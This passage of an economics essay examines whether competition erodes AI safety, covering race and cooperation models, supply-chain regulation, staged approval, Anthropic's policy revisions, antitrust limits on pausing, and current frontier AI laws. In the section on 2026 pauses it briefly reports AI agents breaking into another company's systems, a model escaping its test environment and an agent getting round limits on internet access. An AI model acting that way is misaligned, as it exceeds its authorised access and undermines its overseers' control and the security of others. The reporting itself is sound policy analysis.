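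In an example with two firms, A and B, each firm chooses a level of care between 0 and 1, which is also the chance that its AI will be safe if it wins. A firm's speed is its skill minus its care, and the faster firm wins. Both know that A has 0.3 more skill, so B can win only if its care is more than 0.3 below A's. Each firm values winning safely at 1, a safe win by its rival at 0.5, and a disaster at 0.

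If both firms took full care, A would win and get 1, while B would get 0.5. But B could then cut its care to just under 0.7 and win, which would raise its expected payoff from 0.5 to almost 0.7. A therefore has to lower its care until B no longer gains by overtaking it, which happens at 0.6. B would then have to cut its care below 0.3 to win, which would give it an expected payoff below 0.3, and it can expect 0.3 (half of 0.6) by letting A win. B stays just behind with care of 0.3, so A would lose if it took any more care.

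A wins, the chance of disaster is 40%, and the expected payoffs are 0.6 for A and 0.3 for B. Both firms would do better if they agreed to take full care, but B would have a reason to break the agreement.

A's care equals its lead in skill divided by e, up to a maximum of 1, where e is how much worse it is to lose to a safe rival than to win safely. Armstrong and his co-authors call this enmity. It makes a large difference to the danger:

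| Value of a safe win by the rival | Enmity (e) | A's care | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.3 | 70% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 40% |
| 0.7 | 0.3 | 1 | 0% |

*Racing to the precipice* also concludes that extra teams can increase the danger, especially if taking risks matters more than skill, and that teams can make the race more dangerous by learning about each other. Suppose each firm's skill is equally likely to be anywhere in a range 0.9 wide, and a rival's win is worth nothing to a firm. If two firms know neither their own skill nor each other's, each chooses a care level of 0.45. If they know both, the winner's care averages only 0.3, because firms that know they are nearly equal in skill take almost no care. Adding a third firm would lower each firm's care from 0.45 to 0.3 even if no firm knew its own or its rivals' skill. Halving the range of skill, so that risk-taking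 counts for more, would halve the care.

A minimum standard would help in the case of A and B. If the law required care of at least 0.5, B could overtake A only if A's care rose above 0.8, so A would choose 0.8. The chance of disaster would fall from 40% to 20% and both firms would be better off. With a minimum of 0.7, A could take full care without risk of losing. A minimum below 0.3 would change nothing.

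These results depend on the assumptions that finishing first brings a large prize and that taking care slows a firm down. The model has no customers or courts. The firms fear a disaster because it would ruin them too, but the number of outsiders harmed would not change their choices.

### Five conditions for cooperation

Askell and colleagues also worry about a race, but they consider how customers, courts and regulators give companies some reason to develop AI responsibly. Competition weakens that reason, because a rival may finish first while a company spends time on testing.

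They use a simple game between two companies. A company cooperates if it keeps its investment in safety at an acceptable level and defects if it doesn't. It gets a if both cooperate, b if only it cooperates, c if only it defects and d if both defect. If p is the chance it gives to the other company cooperating, it will cooperate when

pa + (1 − p)b > pc + (1 − p)d.

Suppose a is 8, b is 0, c is 6 and d is 3. The company then cooperates only if it thinks there is more than a 60% chance that the other will. The five conditions are different ways of making cooperation more likely:

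| Condition | Meaning | Change in the example | Chance needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| High trust | Each expects the other to cooperate | p rises | 60% |
| Shared upside | Both gain more by cooperating | a rises to 9 | 50% |
| Low exposure | Cooperating alone costs less | b rises to 1 | 50% |
| Low advantage | Defecting alone gains less | c falls to 5 | 50% |
| Shared downside | Both lose more if both defect | d falls to 2 | 50% |

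A fine of 1 for defecting lowers both c and d, so the company would need only a 40% chance that the other will cooperate to make cooperating worthwhile. If c were 9, the game would be a prisoner's dilemma, like baggage screening at a cost of 110, and the company would do better to defect even if it were certain that the other would cooperate.

Industries sometimes set up their own bodies to change the payoffs. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations inspects American nuclear plants and helps them share good practice. People generally consider it more successful than Responsible Care, the chemical industry's programme. Askell and colleagues suggest this may be because the nuclear institute has an agreement with the government regulator, which can impose meaningful penalties.

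Drug makers also gain by reaching the market early, so Askell and colleagues asked why these companies do not race to the bottom on safety. They think the most plausible answer is that regulation, self-regulation, liability and market forces make the companies bear more of the cost of unsafe products, which raises the "bottom" to a level that regulators and consumers generally accept. They did not test this explanation, and they allow that trying to build a large lead may be a poor strategy in some technological races.

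If their explanation is right, the drug industry is evidence that rules work, not that racing is safe. A company gains little by finishing a drug early if it cannot sell the drug until a regulator approves it. Requiring approval before sale would slow AI developers less if much of the benefit of a new model came from using it inside the company.

Askell and colleagues also acknowledge that being first may not be much of an advantage in AI. Later companies can copy the leader's research, learn from its mistakes and see more clearly what customers and regulators want. If these benefits are large, companies have less reason to hurry. The game also leaves out that companies can cooperate to different degrees or neglect safety without meaning to. Like the baggage-screening model, it covers only one round.

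### When a weak standard lowers safety

A minimum standard that is too low has no effect in the race between A and B, but *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) describes a market in which it does harm. A provider builds a general-purpose model, then a specialist, such as a company serving hospitals, adapts it and sells the result. Each can improve the product's performance and safety, and they share the revenue. Customers pay more for a product that performs better or is safer, but each further improvement costs more than the last.

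In the basic example, the two firms split the revenue equally, and each unit of performance or safety brings in 1 unit of revenue. A firm pays x² to add x units of either. Without regulation, each firm adds 0.25 units of safety, for a total of 0.5. Neither adds more because each pays the whole cost of its improvement but gets only half of the resulting revenue.

Now suppose the law requires the finished product to have at least 0.4 units of safety, and only the specialist has to comply. The two firms together already supply 0.5 units, but the rule lets the provider add none and leave the specialist to supply all 0.4. The provider loses a little revenue by doing this but saves more in costs, so total safety falls to 0.4.

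The same calculation gives these results for other rules:

| Minimum safety | Provider adds | Specialist adds | Final safety | Provider's profit | Specialist's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.38 | 0.38 |
| 0.4, specialist only | 0 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.39 | 0.23 |
| 0.6, specialist only | 0 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.49 | 0.13 |
| 0.5 for the provider, 1 for the specialist | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.44 | 0.44 |

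A stronger rule for the specialist raises safety, but the specialist pays for the whole increase and would leave the market if the rule were strict enough. With suitable minimums for both firms, safety doubles and both earn more than they did without regulation. The firms could not have achieved this by promising each other to add more safety, because each would gain by adding less than it had agreed to.

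Laufer and colleagues proved that some weak rule backfires whenever costs have this general form and both firms would invest in performance and safety without regulation. This remained true when the firms could negotiate how to share the revenue. A rule that applied only to the provider never backfired. In the model, however, a specialist can only add to the safety of the AI it receives. Laufer and colleagues note that adapting a real AI model can make it less safe, which would be a reason to regulate the specialist too.

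### Competition among a provider's customers

In *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, Tsoy (2026) studied a similar supply chain but did not find that weak rules backfire. In Tsoy's model, one provider sells access to a language model to several competing firms, such as travel agencies whose chatbots sometimes give customers bad legal advice about cancelling a booking. When this happens, the agencies lose reputation or are fined. The provider decides how much safety training to do and then negotiates a fee with each agency. The agencies can add their own safety training before they compete for customers.

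An agency with fewer accidents has lower costs, so it can take business from its rivals. Tsoy found that the agencies therefore generally invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's total profit. If the provider does more safety training, the agencies do less, but the total never falls.

The provider invests more in safety as more firms use its model, but it may still invest less than would be best for the industry. Suppose some extra training would cost the provider $4,000 and save each agency $1,000 of its own safety work, and the provider can recover 30% of that saving through higher fees. With 20 agencies, it recovers $6,000 and does the training. With five, it would recover only $1,500, so it doesn't, even though the agencies would save $5,000 in total.

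The number of firms is distinct from how fiercely they compete. If the agencies' services become more alike, customers can switch more easily. A fee for each token, the small unit of text by which providers often charge, then reduces an agency's sales more. The provider can recover less of the value of its safety training, so it does less of that training. Fiercer competition can also reduce the total amount of safety training by cutting the agencies' profits. Tsoy's results therefore do not support a general claim that competition makes AI safer.

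Tsoy attributes the lack of backfiring to treating costs, competition and bargaining differently. The timing of the bargain probably matters a lot. In the model by Laufer and colleagues, the firms agree how to share the revenue before either invests, so the provider can leave work to the specialist without losing its share. In Tsoy's model, the provider negotiates its fee after its safety training, and an agency that has to do more work itself will pay less for the AI model.

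Bargaining also limits the effect of liability in Tsoy's model. If a government moves part of the agencies' liability to the provider, the provider charges higher fees to cover it, and nobody's investment in safety changes. A minimum standard for either the provider or the agencies never lowers safety, and a high enough one raises it. But a very strict standard could drive the provider out of the market or lead the agencies to stop using AI. Tsoy assumes perfect enforcement and leaves out catastrophic risks.

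### Liability, taxes and staged approval

Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2025) studied harm to people other than the buyer and seller in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*. Their model has a single developer, a population of possible users and a regulator. The developer can test its product on a limited number of people before deciding whether to release it to everyone. Users pay for the benefit they expect, but each sale also harms the rest of the population by an amount nobody knows in advance.

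Suppose a user will pay $20 for the product, and each sale is expected to harm 1,000 people by 3 cents apiece, or $30 in total. The sale makes society $10 worse off, but the developer earns $20 and bears almost none of the harm, so it releases the product.

Liability for the full $30 of harm would stop the sale if the developer agreed with that estimate. But Guerreiro and colleagues assume that developers are more optimistic than the rest of society. If the developer expects only $10 of harm, it will still sell the product. It may also be judgment-proof, meaning that it could not pay the full damages, and would then ignore any harm beyond what it could pay for.

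The regulator could instead charge a tax before release, based on its own estimate of the harm. A tax of $30 would stop this sale even if the developer were optimistic or had little money. But the tax works less well for the trial. The best size for a trial depends on the value of what it might reveal and the harm it might do. An optimistic developer overrates the chance of good results, so it tries the product on too many people. The regulator could correct for this only if it knew what the developer believed, but the developer would pay less tax by pretending to be pessimistic.

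Under staged approval, the regulator doesn't need to know the developer's beliefs. If the uncertainty is small, the regulator allows immediate release. Otherwise it requires a trial with a limited number of people, looks at the results and either permits full release or orders the developer to withdraw the product. In the model, this produces the best possible outcome for society, even if the developer can't pay for the harm it causes. Britain's financial regulator has used a similar method since 2015, when it began letting firms try new products on limited groups of customers.

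This result requires a competent regulator that weighs everyone's interests correctly and sees the results of the trial. It also assumes that withdrawing a product ends the harm, which would not be true of a model already copied or used to cause a disaster. The conclusion was weaker in an earlier version of the paper, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2023), where the developer also chose how innovative to make the product and staged approval did not guarantee that it would choose what was best for society.

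### Why the results differ

The models disagree mainly because they make different assumptions about who bears the harm, how buyers respond to safety and whether it pays to be first:

| Model | Who bears the harm | Do buyers respond to safety? | Does being first matter? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Armstrong and colleagues | All the competing firms | There are no buyers | Yes |
| Askell and colleagues | Companies, customers and outsiders | Yes, if they can see it | Yes |
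| Laufer and colleagues | The model has no separate victims | Yes, they pay more for it | No |
| Tsoy | The firms that use the model | Indirectly, through accident costs | No |
| Guerreiro and colleagues | Mostly people outside the sale | Yes, for harm to themselves | No |

If harm falls only on outsiders, customers have no selfish reason to pay for safety. In the model by Laufer and colleagues, the firms would then add no safety without a rule, so a weak rule could not backfire by reducing safety, as it can where the market already provides some. Tsoy's agencies would also lose their reason to invest if victims were strangers who could neither sue them nor damage their reputation.

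Developers have less incentive to make products safe when customers cannot tell a safe product from a dangerous one. Laufer and colleagues assume that revenue rises with safety, which would not be true in that case. Guerreiro and colleagues examine a related case in which users ignore the harm a product may do to them. The developer can then charge more for a harmful product than if users considered the harm, and its decisions move further from what is best for society, but staged approval still works.

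The two models also differ in which firms compete. In the race model, Armstrong and colleagues describe developers trying to build a powerful AI before anyone else, while Tsoy describes businesses that all use an existing one. Both models could be right about the same industry. Travel agencies could press a provider for a more reliable chatbot while the provider cuts short the testing of its next model to stay ahead of another developer. None of these papers measures how strong either pressure is.

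## How AI developers and governments have acted

Will Hunt's *The Flight to Safety-Critical AI* (2020) was an early attempt to find out whether competition makes AI developers careless. Hunt interviewed experts on the use of AI in aviation and found limited evidence of a race to the bottom and some evidence of a long, slow race to the top. Aviation companies were slow to adopt modern AI for tasks on which lives depended. An aircraft maker cannot sell such a system until regulators certify it, so it gains little by finishing before its rivals. Interviews can't separate the effect of regulation from the industry's own caution. When developers of frontier AI began making safety promises in 2023, they had no regulator that certified their systems before sale.

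### Anthropic's pledge to pause

In September 2023, Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, published its Responsible Scaling Policy, one of the best-known safety promises. The policy matched levels of AI capability with the safeguards each would need. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the company committed to pause development and release if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level. Anthropic could revise the policy, and had warned that it might if rivals went ahead without similar safeguards.

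Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which took effect in February 2026, no longer contains the pledge. Anthropic blamed a collective action problem. It argued that if one developer paused while others carried on without strong safeguards, the least careful companies would set the pace and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic added that this had not happened yet but seemed likely enough to prepare for.

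The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The two differ most for models that could speed up AI research so much that two years of progress would take one. Anthropic recommends that every developer of such a model show that even attackers backed by the most powerful states could not use or steal it to cause a catastrophe. Its own more modest plans include ambitious research on security, records of all critical development work, and risk reports that at least one outside expert has reviewed.

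Anthropic still promises to delay a highly capable model in two situations. If it is clearly ahead of every competitor, it will wait until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that all its competitors at that level of capability can make such an argument, it will wait until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs. It makes no promise to delay in a close race with even one careless rival.

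The first promise matches the race model of Armstrong and his co-authors, in which a firm can take more care the further ahead it is. The second is like an airline's promise to screen its bags as long as all other airlines do. A single careless competitor releases Anthropic from it. If four rivals each had an independent 80% chance of being careful enough, there would be only a 41% chance that all of them were. By July 2026 Anthropic had revised the policy four more times, and the policy still had an appendix of commitments about competitors.

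This is good evidence that one developer expected competition to limit its care, but weaker evidence that competition had already done so, because any company that drops a promise would rather blame its rivals than itself. Anthropic (2026) also gave reasons that have less to do with rivals. It often could not tell from its tests whether a model had crossed a danger threshold. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low. But a longer laboratory trial did not clearly show that the risk was high. Some safeguards were also beyond any single company. The research organisation RAND had concluded that the highest level of security was not yet possible and would probably need help from national security agencies. A developer without rivals would have had both problems too, but it could have waited for solutions.

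Under its old policy, Anthropic introduced stronger safeguards against chemical and biological misuse in May 2025, without waiting for an agreement and at what it considered a reasonable cost. It also credits that policy with encouraging OpenAI and Google DeepMind to adopt broadly similar ones, though the British government was also asking developers to publish their safety policies in 2023, so Anthropic's example may not have been the only cause. Still, this record suggests that a firm will raise safety alone when doing so is fairly cheap, as the baggage-screening model predicts.

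### The pauses of 2026

During a test in July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI and Anthropic then slowed parts of their work several times, although no agreement required them to.

| 2026 | Company | Decision | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| August | OpenAI | Announced a two-week pause in part of its training | An unreleased model had escaped its test environment |
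| August | Anthropic | Reported pausing its riskier training environments for several weeks | To improve security and the models' behaviour |
| September | OpenAI | Paused other training and use of its most capable models with tools | An agent got round limits on its internet access |
| September | OpenAI | Shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | The model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope |
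| November | Anthropic | Delayed training its next model by at least six weeks | Precaution, with no particular incident |

Reuters reported in September, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, that OpenAI had shelved the release. Pressure from buyers could explain the decision. A business that lets an AI agent work on its files wants one that stays within its instructions, and it may soon notice if the agent doesn't. This part of safety is therefore closer than the risk of a plane crash to an experience good, whose quality buyers learn through use. OpenAI may also have feared lawsuits from people who weren't its customers, or have thought the release was wrong whatever customers wanted.

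Pressure from customers is a less likely explanation for the training pauses, because customers do not see a model during training. A developer has its own reasons to keep an agent from escaping, such as protecting its computers and test results. It might also have to compensate any company the agent breaks into. No state frontier AI law then in force required a developer to stop training after such an incident, so the law could have encouraged the pauses only through the threat of lawsuits or stricter rules later.

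Reputation probably mattered as well. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that OpenAI moved resources towards safety after the escape. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) links the company's more cautious attitude to resignations, public warnings from former researchers and disclosures about the incidents. The same article raises the possibility that pausing training cost OpenAI less than usual. In September the company was so short of computing power that it stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT plan, and a pause would have freed capacity for customers if the same machines could be used for both.

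Conviction is the hardest motive to check. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, described the Hugging Face incident as the first security breach he had felt "viscerally". In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published in November, he and his colleagues wrote that the September pause had done real harm to the company's competitive position and that they had paused without knowing what standards their rivals applied. If so, OpenAI did not act as a firm in a prisoner's dilemma would. But only the company knows how much the pause hurt it, and it has a reason to emphasise the sacrifice.

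A short pause can also be profitable. Suppose each week of delay costs a developer $100 million, and repairs made during the pause lower the chance of an accident from 20% to 5%. If the accident would cost the developer $2 billion in lost customers and damages, the repairs are worth $300 million to it, so it would pause for up to three weeks without any concern for others. If the accident would also do $4 billion of harm to outsiders who could not recover their losses, the repairs are worth $900 million to society, which would justify a pause of up to nine weeks. A two-week pause therefore shows that a developer has some reason to be careful, but not that it is careful enough.

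Anthropic's shares had been trading for less than two weeks when it announced its delay in November, so their price gives a rough idea of what investors thought. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the shares rose about 7% when the market opened after the announcement. The rise was worth roughly $90 billion, based on the company value of around $1.3 trillion given in Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. It followed a precaution, unlike the fall in an airline's shares that usually follows a crash.

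This is not an event study, though, because nobody has subtracted the movement of the whole market. Over the weekend, unconfirmed rumours had also spread in the industry that Anthropic had found a way for AI to break encryption, and these may have excited investors more than the delay did. Investors may also have been relieved that the delay was only six weeks, or have expected the legislation that Anthropic proposed the same day to hold back its rivals. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, described the company's delays as costly.

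### Developers ask for common rules

In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI developers signed a statement, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to help build the tools needed to slow AI development if that became necessary, according to Fortune (2026). The signatories included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. Leo Gao, who works at OpenAI, went further, saying developers had to coordinate a slowdown to survive.

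The letter resembles the hockey players' votes for a helmet rule. But an employee gives up little by signing a letter, and the signatories asked only for the ability to slow development, so the letter does not show how much delay they would accept.

In September, Amodei made a more specific proposal in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He asked developers to give independent evaluators the same kind of access as employees. He also asked democratic governments and industry to manage the pace of development together, and the United States to seek cooperation with China on safety. Anthropic committed to admitting the evaluators without waiting for other developers. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* reports that Altman and Elon Musk, who heads a rival developer, supported the call the same day. A few days earlier, according to Reuters, OpenAI had called for mandatory national safety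 rules.

The offer of embedded evaluators is useful evidence because a developer that lets outsiders see its work may lose secrets, and the outsiders may find faults. The offer also shows how much developers can narrow a voluntary promise. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger thezvi praises Anthropic and OpenAI for letting evaluators in but argues that neither gives them fully employee-like access, partly because the companies want to protect their intellectual property.

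In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei 2026) proposed a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, limits on using AI to build more capable AI, and control of the pace of development. It suggested requiring developers to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much more powerful model to help develop the next one. Anthropic said it would try a 14-day wait on its own, about a sixth to a quarter as long. This shows the difference between what a firm will do alone and what it will accept as a rule for everyone. A firm that feared falling behind would act this way, but so would one that wanted credit for supporting a strict rule it did not expect Congress to pass.

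Amodei also thinks competition can raise safety. When recruits choose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why, and he says those companies then become much more interested in it. This differs from the usual argument about reputation because engineers can judge a developer's methods much better than customers can. If good engineers are scarce, they can punish a careless employer by working elsewhere. But the evidence is Amodei's own recollection, and thezvi points out that recruits may praise a practice because they want to fit in at Anthropic.

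### The suspicion of self-interest

Opponents suspect that the leading companies want rules because smaller ones could not afford to follow them. Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), one of the two main US antitrust agencies, said that, in his personal opinion, "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for regulation and an antitrust exemption together. According to The Indian Express's *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*, he thought such companies wanted barriers to entry to protect them from challengers. Aidan Gomez, a co-founder of the smaller Canadian developer Cohere, argued that a few companies with similar commercial interests should not write the rules under an antitrust waiver.

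The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* compares Amodei's proposals to a drug approval system designed by brand-name drug makers to keep out cheaper copies. It objects in particular to restrictions on open models, which anyone can download and run. Such restrictions could hurt competitors of any size, since developers cannot easily add safeguards to a model after people have downloaded it. That difficulty is also a reason to test open models more carefully before release, so the same restrictions could protect both the public and Anthropic's sales.

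Defenders reply that the proposed rules would spare small firms. Amodei has repeatedly asked for lighter burdens on companies that are not working at the frontier, according to an article on the legal website Lawfare. Anthropic's policy also recommends sparing smaller developers unnecessary paperwork. Such an exemption saves small firms the fixed cost of compliance, but it does less for a company that is about to catch up with the leaders, because the full cost begins just as the company becomes a serious rival.

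The details of a rule are better evidence of regulatory capture than the motives of the firms that support it. A 60-day wait before using a new model in research would probably burden Anthropic more than Cohere, because Anthropic has more powerful models and depends heavily on them for its own work. A long, expensive test before every release could instead favour Anthropic. Capture theory therefore fits some of these proposals much better than others.

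### Why developers cannot simply agree to slow down

Companies could try to make an agreement among themselves rather than wait for a law. The Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law, forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts treat some kinds, such as price-fixing, as illegal in themselves. They judge most others by the "rule of reason", examining how an agreement affects competition in practice. The law firm Holland & Knight warns that a court could treat an agreement on the pace of AI development as a deal between competitors to restrict output or slow innovation.

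In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the US Supreme Court held that the Sherman Act does not allow a defence based on the claim that competition itself is unreasonable. A professional body had defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that low bids would lead engineers to do poor and dangerous work, which is a version of the hidden-quality argument. AI developers who agreed to slow down because racing is dangerous would have to explain why their case was different.

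How much legal risk the companies run depends on what they agree to do:

| Form of cooperation | Likely antitrust risk |
|---|---|
| Sharing technical details of a cyberattack | Low, under a 2014 statement by the US antitrust agencies |
| Developing a safety test together | Moderate, depending on who may take part and what else the firms discuss |
| Agreeing when to train or release models | High, because it directly limits what customers can buy |

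Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* explains that the 2014 statement covers information such as signs of an attack and ways to defend against it, but does not settle whether firms may agree on the pace of development or the timing of releases. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, argues that fear of an antitrust investigation may discourage even clearly beneficial cooperation. Another Lawfare article suggests a fairly modest remedy, which is for the agencies to announce that they will judge good-faith safety research by the rule of reason.

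AI companies disagree about how much protection they need from antitrust law. Amodei asked for a narrow waiver for certain conversations about safety. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's top lobbyist, said OpenAI had been discussing safety with Anthropic and Google for several weeks and did not need a waiver to do so. But Koenig (2026) reports in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* that AI companies had asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption that would cover a coordinated slowdown. Jonathan Kanter, who used to run the Justice Department's antitrust division, said genuine safety work does not need an exemption because the law does not prohibit it. Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*.

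Kanter and Lehane are persuasive about sharing safety research, which carries less legal risk, but an agreement to delay models would still be legally risky. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, thinks antitrust law might prevent a coordinated pause even if the companies could verify that everyone was complying.

AI companies that agree to slow down risk a lawsuit. In September 2026, nine days after Amodei's first essay, Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) reported a claim that the four companies had coordinated to slow AI development, potentially harming paying subscribers. The accusation does not prove that they had an agreement, but the case shows whose interests antitrust law usually protects. Subscribers who get a worse product can sue, while the people a delay would make safer are mostly not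 customers and have no obvious part in the case.

A law would avoid most of this difficulty. Companies that obey a government's rule have not made an agreement with one another, and US antitrust law generally lets competitors lobby together for a new rule. The obstacle to private agreements therefore somewhat strengthens the case for public rules, provided the government can write good ones.

### What the current rules require

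Governments have written several rules for frontier AI, but most require developers to disclose their safety practices and largely leave the level of safety to them.

| Rule | Status | Disclosure | Outside audit | Level of safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Duties since August 2025, enforceable since August 2026 | Required | Expected in many cases under a voluntary code | Developers of the most capable models must assess and reduce serious risks |
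| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Required | Not required | Developers must follow their own published plan |
| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect in January 2027 | Required | Not required | Developers must follow their own published plan |
| White House accord | Signed in September 2026, voluntary | No legal duty | Promised | No legal minimum |

The main duties in California's SB 53 apply to developers that train models with very large amounts of computing power and have annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, follow it, and report serious incidents to the state. The law also forbids materially false statements about those risks and protects employees who report dangers. In Grossman's theory, safe firms reveal that they are safe only if sellers cannot lie, and this law helps meet that condition. Another California law,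 AB 2013, requires developers to publish information about their training data.

SB 53 requires a developer to follow its own plan but does not say how strict the plan must be, so each company partly writes its own process standard and has a reason to promise less. According to thezvi, Anthropic wrote a compliance framework for SB 53 separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy, so its legal promises are in a different document from its more ambitious ones. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which is 0.2% of revenue for the smallest company that has to publish a plan. A fine of that size would not stop a firm from racing, but the embarrassment of a public case might deter it.

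The EU's rules go further. A developer of one of the most capable general-purpose models must test it, assess and reduce the risks it poses to society, protect it from theft and report serious incidents. The European Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and can order it to restrict or withdraw a model. But the developer does not need the Commission's approval before release. The law also sets no numerical limit comparable to the 17.8-centimetre limit for burnt pyjama fabric, so much depends on what officials accept as a sufficient reduction in risk.

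President Trump and the heads of six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed the White House accord. It covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board. An auditor can find faults that customers cannot see, but the accord does not legally oblige a company to correct them.

These rules draw heavily on what companies were already doing. GovAI describes the developers' own safety policies as a foundation for the laws in California, New York and the EU. This supports Amodei's idea of a race to the top, in which one firm's practice becomes a requirement for all. Because the laws mostly require what the leading developers had already accepted, they probably changed those companies' conduct less than they would change a careless rival's.

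Disclosure, like a safety label, gives buyers no selfish reason to pay to protect outsiders. Published risk reports may still help outsiders, because regulators, journalists and employees can use them to press for changes, and an injured person can use a broken promise as evidence in court. Amodei wants to keep liability alongside regulation and opposes a federal law that would stop states from setting stricter safety rules. This combination is close to the one that works best in Shavell's model.

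Legislators have twice come close to setting a minimum standard. California's SB 1047 would have forbidden developers to release a powerful model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. The New York legislature passed a similar ban in the RAISE Act in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Act that December on condition that the legislature amend it. The amended version is much closer to California's SB 53 and leaves out the ban.

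## Where the analogies hold and fail for frontier AI

The bans that California's governor vetoed and New York dropped would have treated a powerful AI model rather like an aircraft, which may not carry passengers until it meets a safety standard. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei asks for a similar federal rule and names the FAA as an agency to copy. He compares AI to cars, airplanes and drugs, which a modern economy needs but which can kill many people if badly designed or operated. Under his proposal, independent experts would test the largest models for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control over AI systems, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could then block a model that posed an unacceptable risk. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reported in June that he no longer considered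 transparency laws sufficient.

Other writers draw different lessons from aviation. Murdick and Vogel (2025), in *AI needs the equivalent of the ‘black box’ in aviation*, want AI systems to record what happened before a failure, as flight recorders do, and companies to report serious incidents. Gizmodo's *Flying is safe thanks to data and cooperation* proposes an AI version of the Commercial Aviation Safety Team. Regroup Playbook's *Look to the Skies* recommends the UN agency ICAO as a model for common technical standards that each country enforces itself. Center for AI Policy's *What Boeing’s Negligence Reveals About Corporate Incentives* (2024) warns that AI executives under pressure to meet a launch date may be tempted to take shortcuts, as Boeing did when it withheld information about the 737 MAX from its regulator.

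The comparison with consumer products is less common. *AI-Relevant Regulation*, an online post whose author disclaims any expertise, makes it because OpenAI and Anthropic list their models as products on their websites. The post looks at how the CPSC regulates children's products. A private laboratory approved by the agency must test each product before sale and again after any material change. While production continues, the manufacturer must repeat the tests at least every one to three years.

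Some of these proposals could work even if others failed. Incident reports could be useful even if nobody knew how to write a release test, and a release test could work in one country without an international agency.

### Who gets hurt

Airline passengers and parents buying pyjamas have a personal reason to want safety, even if they cannot see it. The worst harm from frontier AI would mostly fall on people who had nothing to do with the sale, although some failures would hurt customers too:

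| Failure | Who suffers | Would an informed customer pay to prevent it? |
|---|---|---|
| An agent deletes a company's files | The customer | Yes |
| A self-driving car misreads a junction | Its passengers and other road users | Partly |
| An agent breaks into another firm's computers | The other firm | Only to avoid blame |
| A terrorist uses a model to help make a biological weapon | The public | No, because the customer wants the harm |

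A terrorist may want a dangerous AI model, whereas buyers of air tickets and nightwear don't want a dangerous product. A label showing how fast pyjamas burn would help parents choose, but a published finding that a model is unusually good at designing viruses could help a terrorist choose which model to use.

AI is most like airlines when its users' own safety depends on it. Mukunda gives the example of self-driving cars, and notes that badly designed AI could be very dangerous in such uses even if fears of an existential threat prove unfounded. Customers would also suffer in a large disaster, along with the rest of the public.

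That gives customers less reason to pay for safety than it might seem. Suppose a disaster would cost each of 300 million people $1,000, and a tenth of them use a developer's model. Safeguards that lowered the chance of the disaster from 2% to 1% would be worth $3 billion to the population and $300 million to the customers, or $10 per customer. But as with the noisy bakery, one customer's choice would make hardly any difference, so she would get almost nothing for her $10. Askell and colleagues add that future generations cannot punish a company, and that some damage, such as a general loss of trust in online information, is hard to trace to any one firm.

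Aviation rules also protect bystanders, but most of the evidence on airline safety concerns the people on board. Even when an accident killed an airline's own customers, its shareholders lost only a small fraction of what the accident cost society. Buyers would probably react less to harm done to strangers. That is a reason to rely more on binding rules in AI than in aviation, and less on safety reports addressed to buyers.

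### Strips of cloth and test questions

Laboratories can repeat a flame test and anyone can count plane crashes, but nobody has an equally dependable measure of the danger from an AI model. Askell and colleagues explain that a model can receive far more inputs than anyone could try, and that regulators who cannot assess the risk may be too strict or too lenient.

Suppose a tester sends a model 3,000 requests and gets no dangerous answers. She can be 95% confident that the model fails less than about once in 1,000 requests. If the public sends it 100 million requests a day, that failure rate would still allow up to about 100,000 failures a day. To rule out a failure rate above 1 in 10 million with the same confidence, she would need about 30 million requests without a failure, and they would have to resemble the ones real users send.

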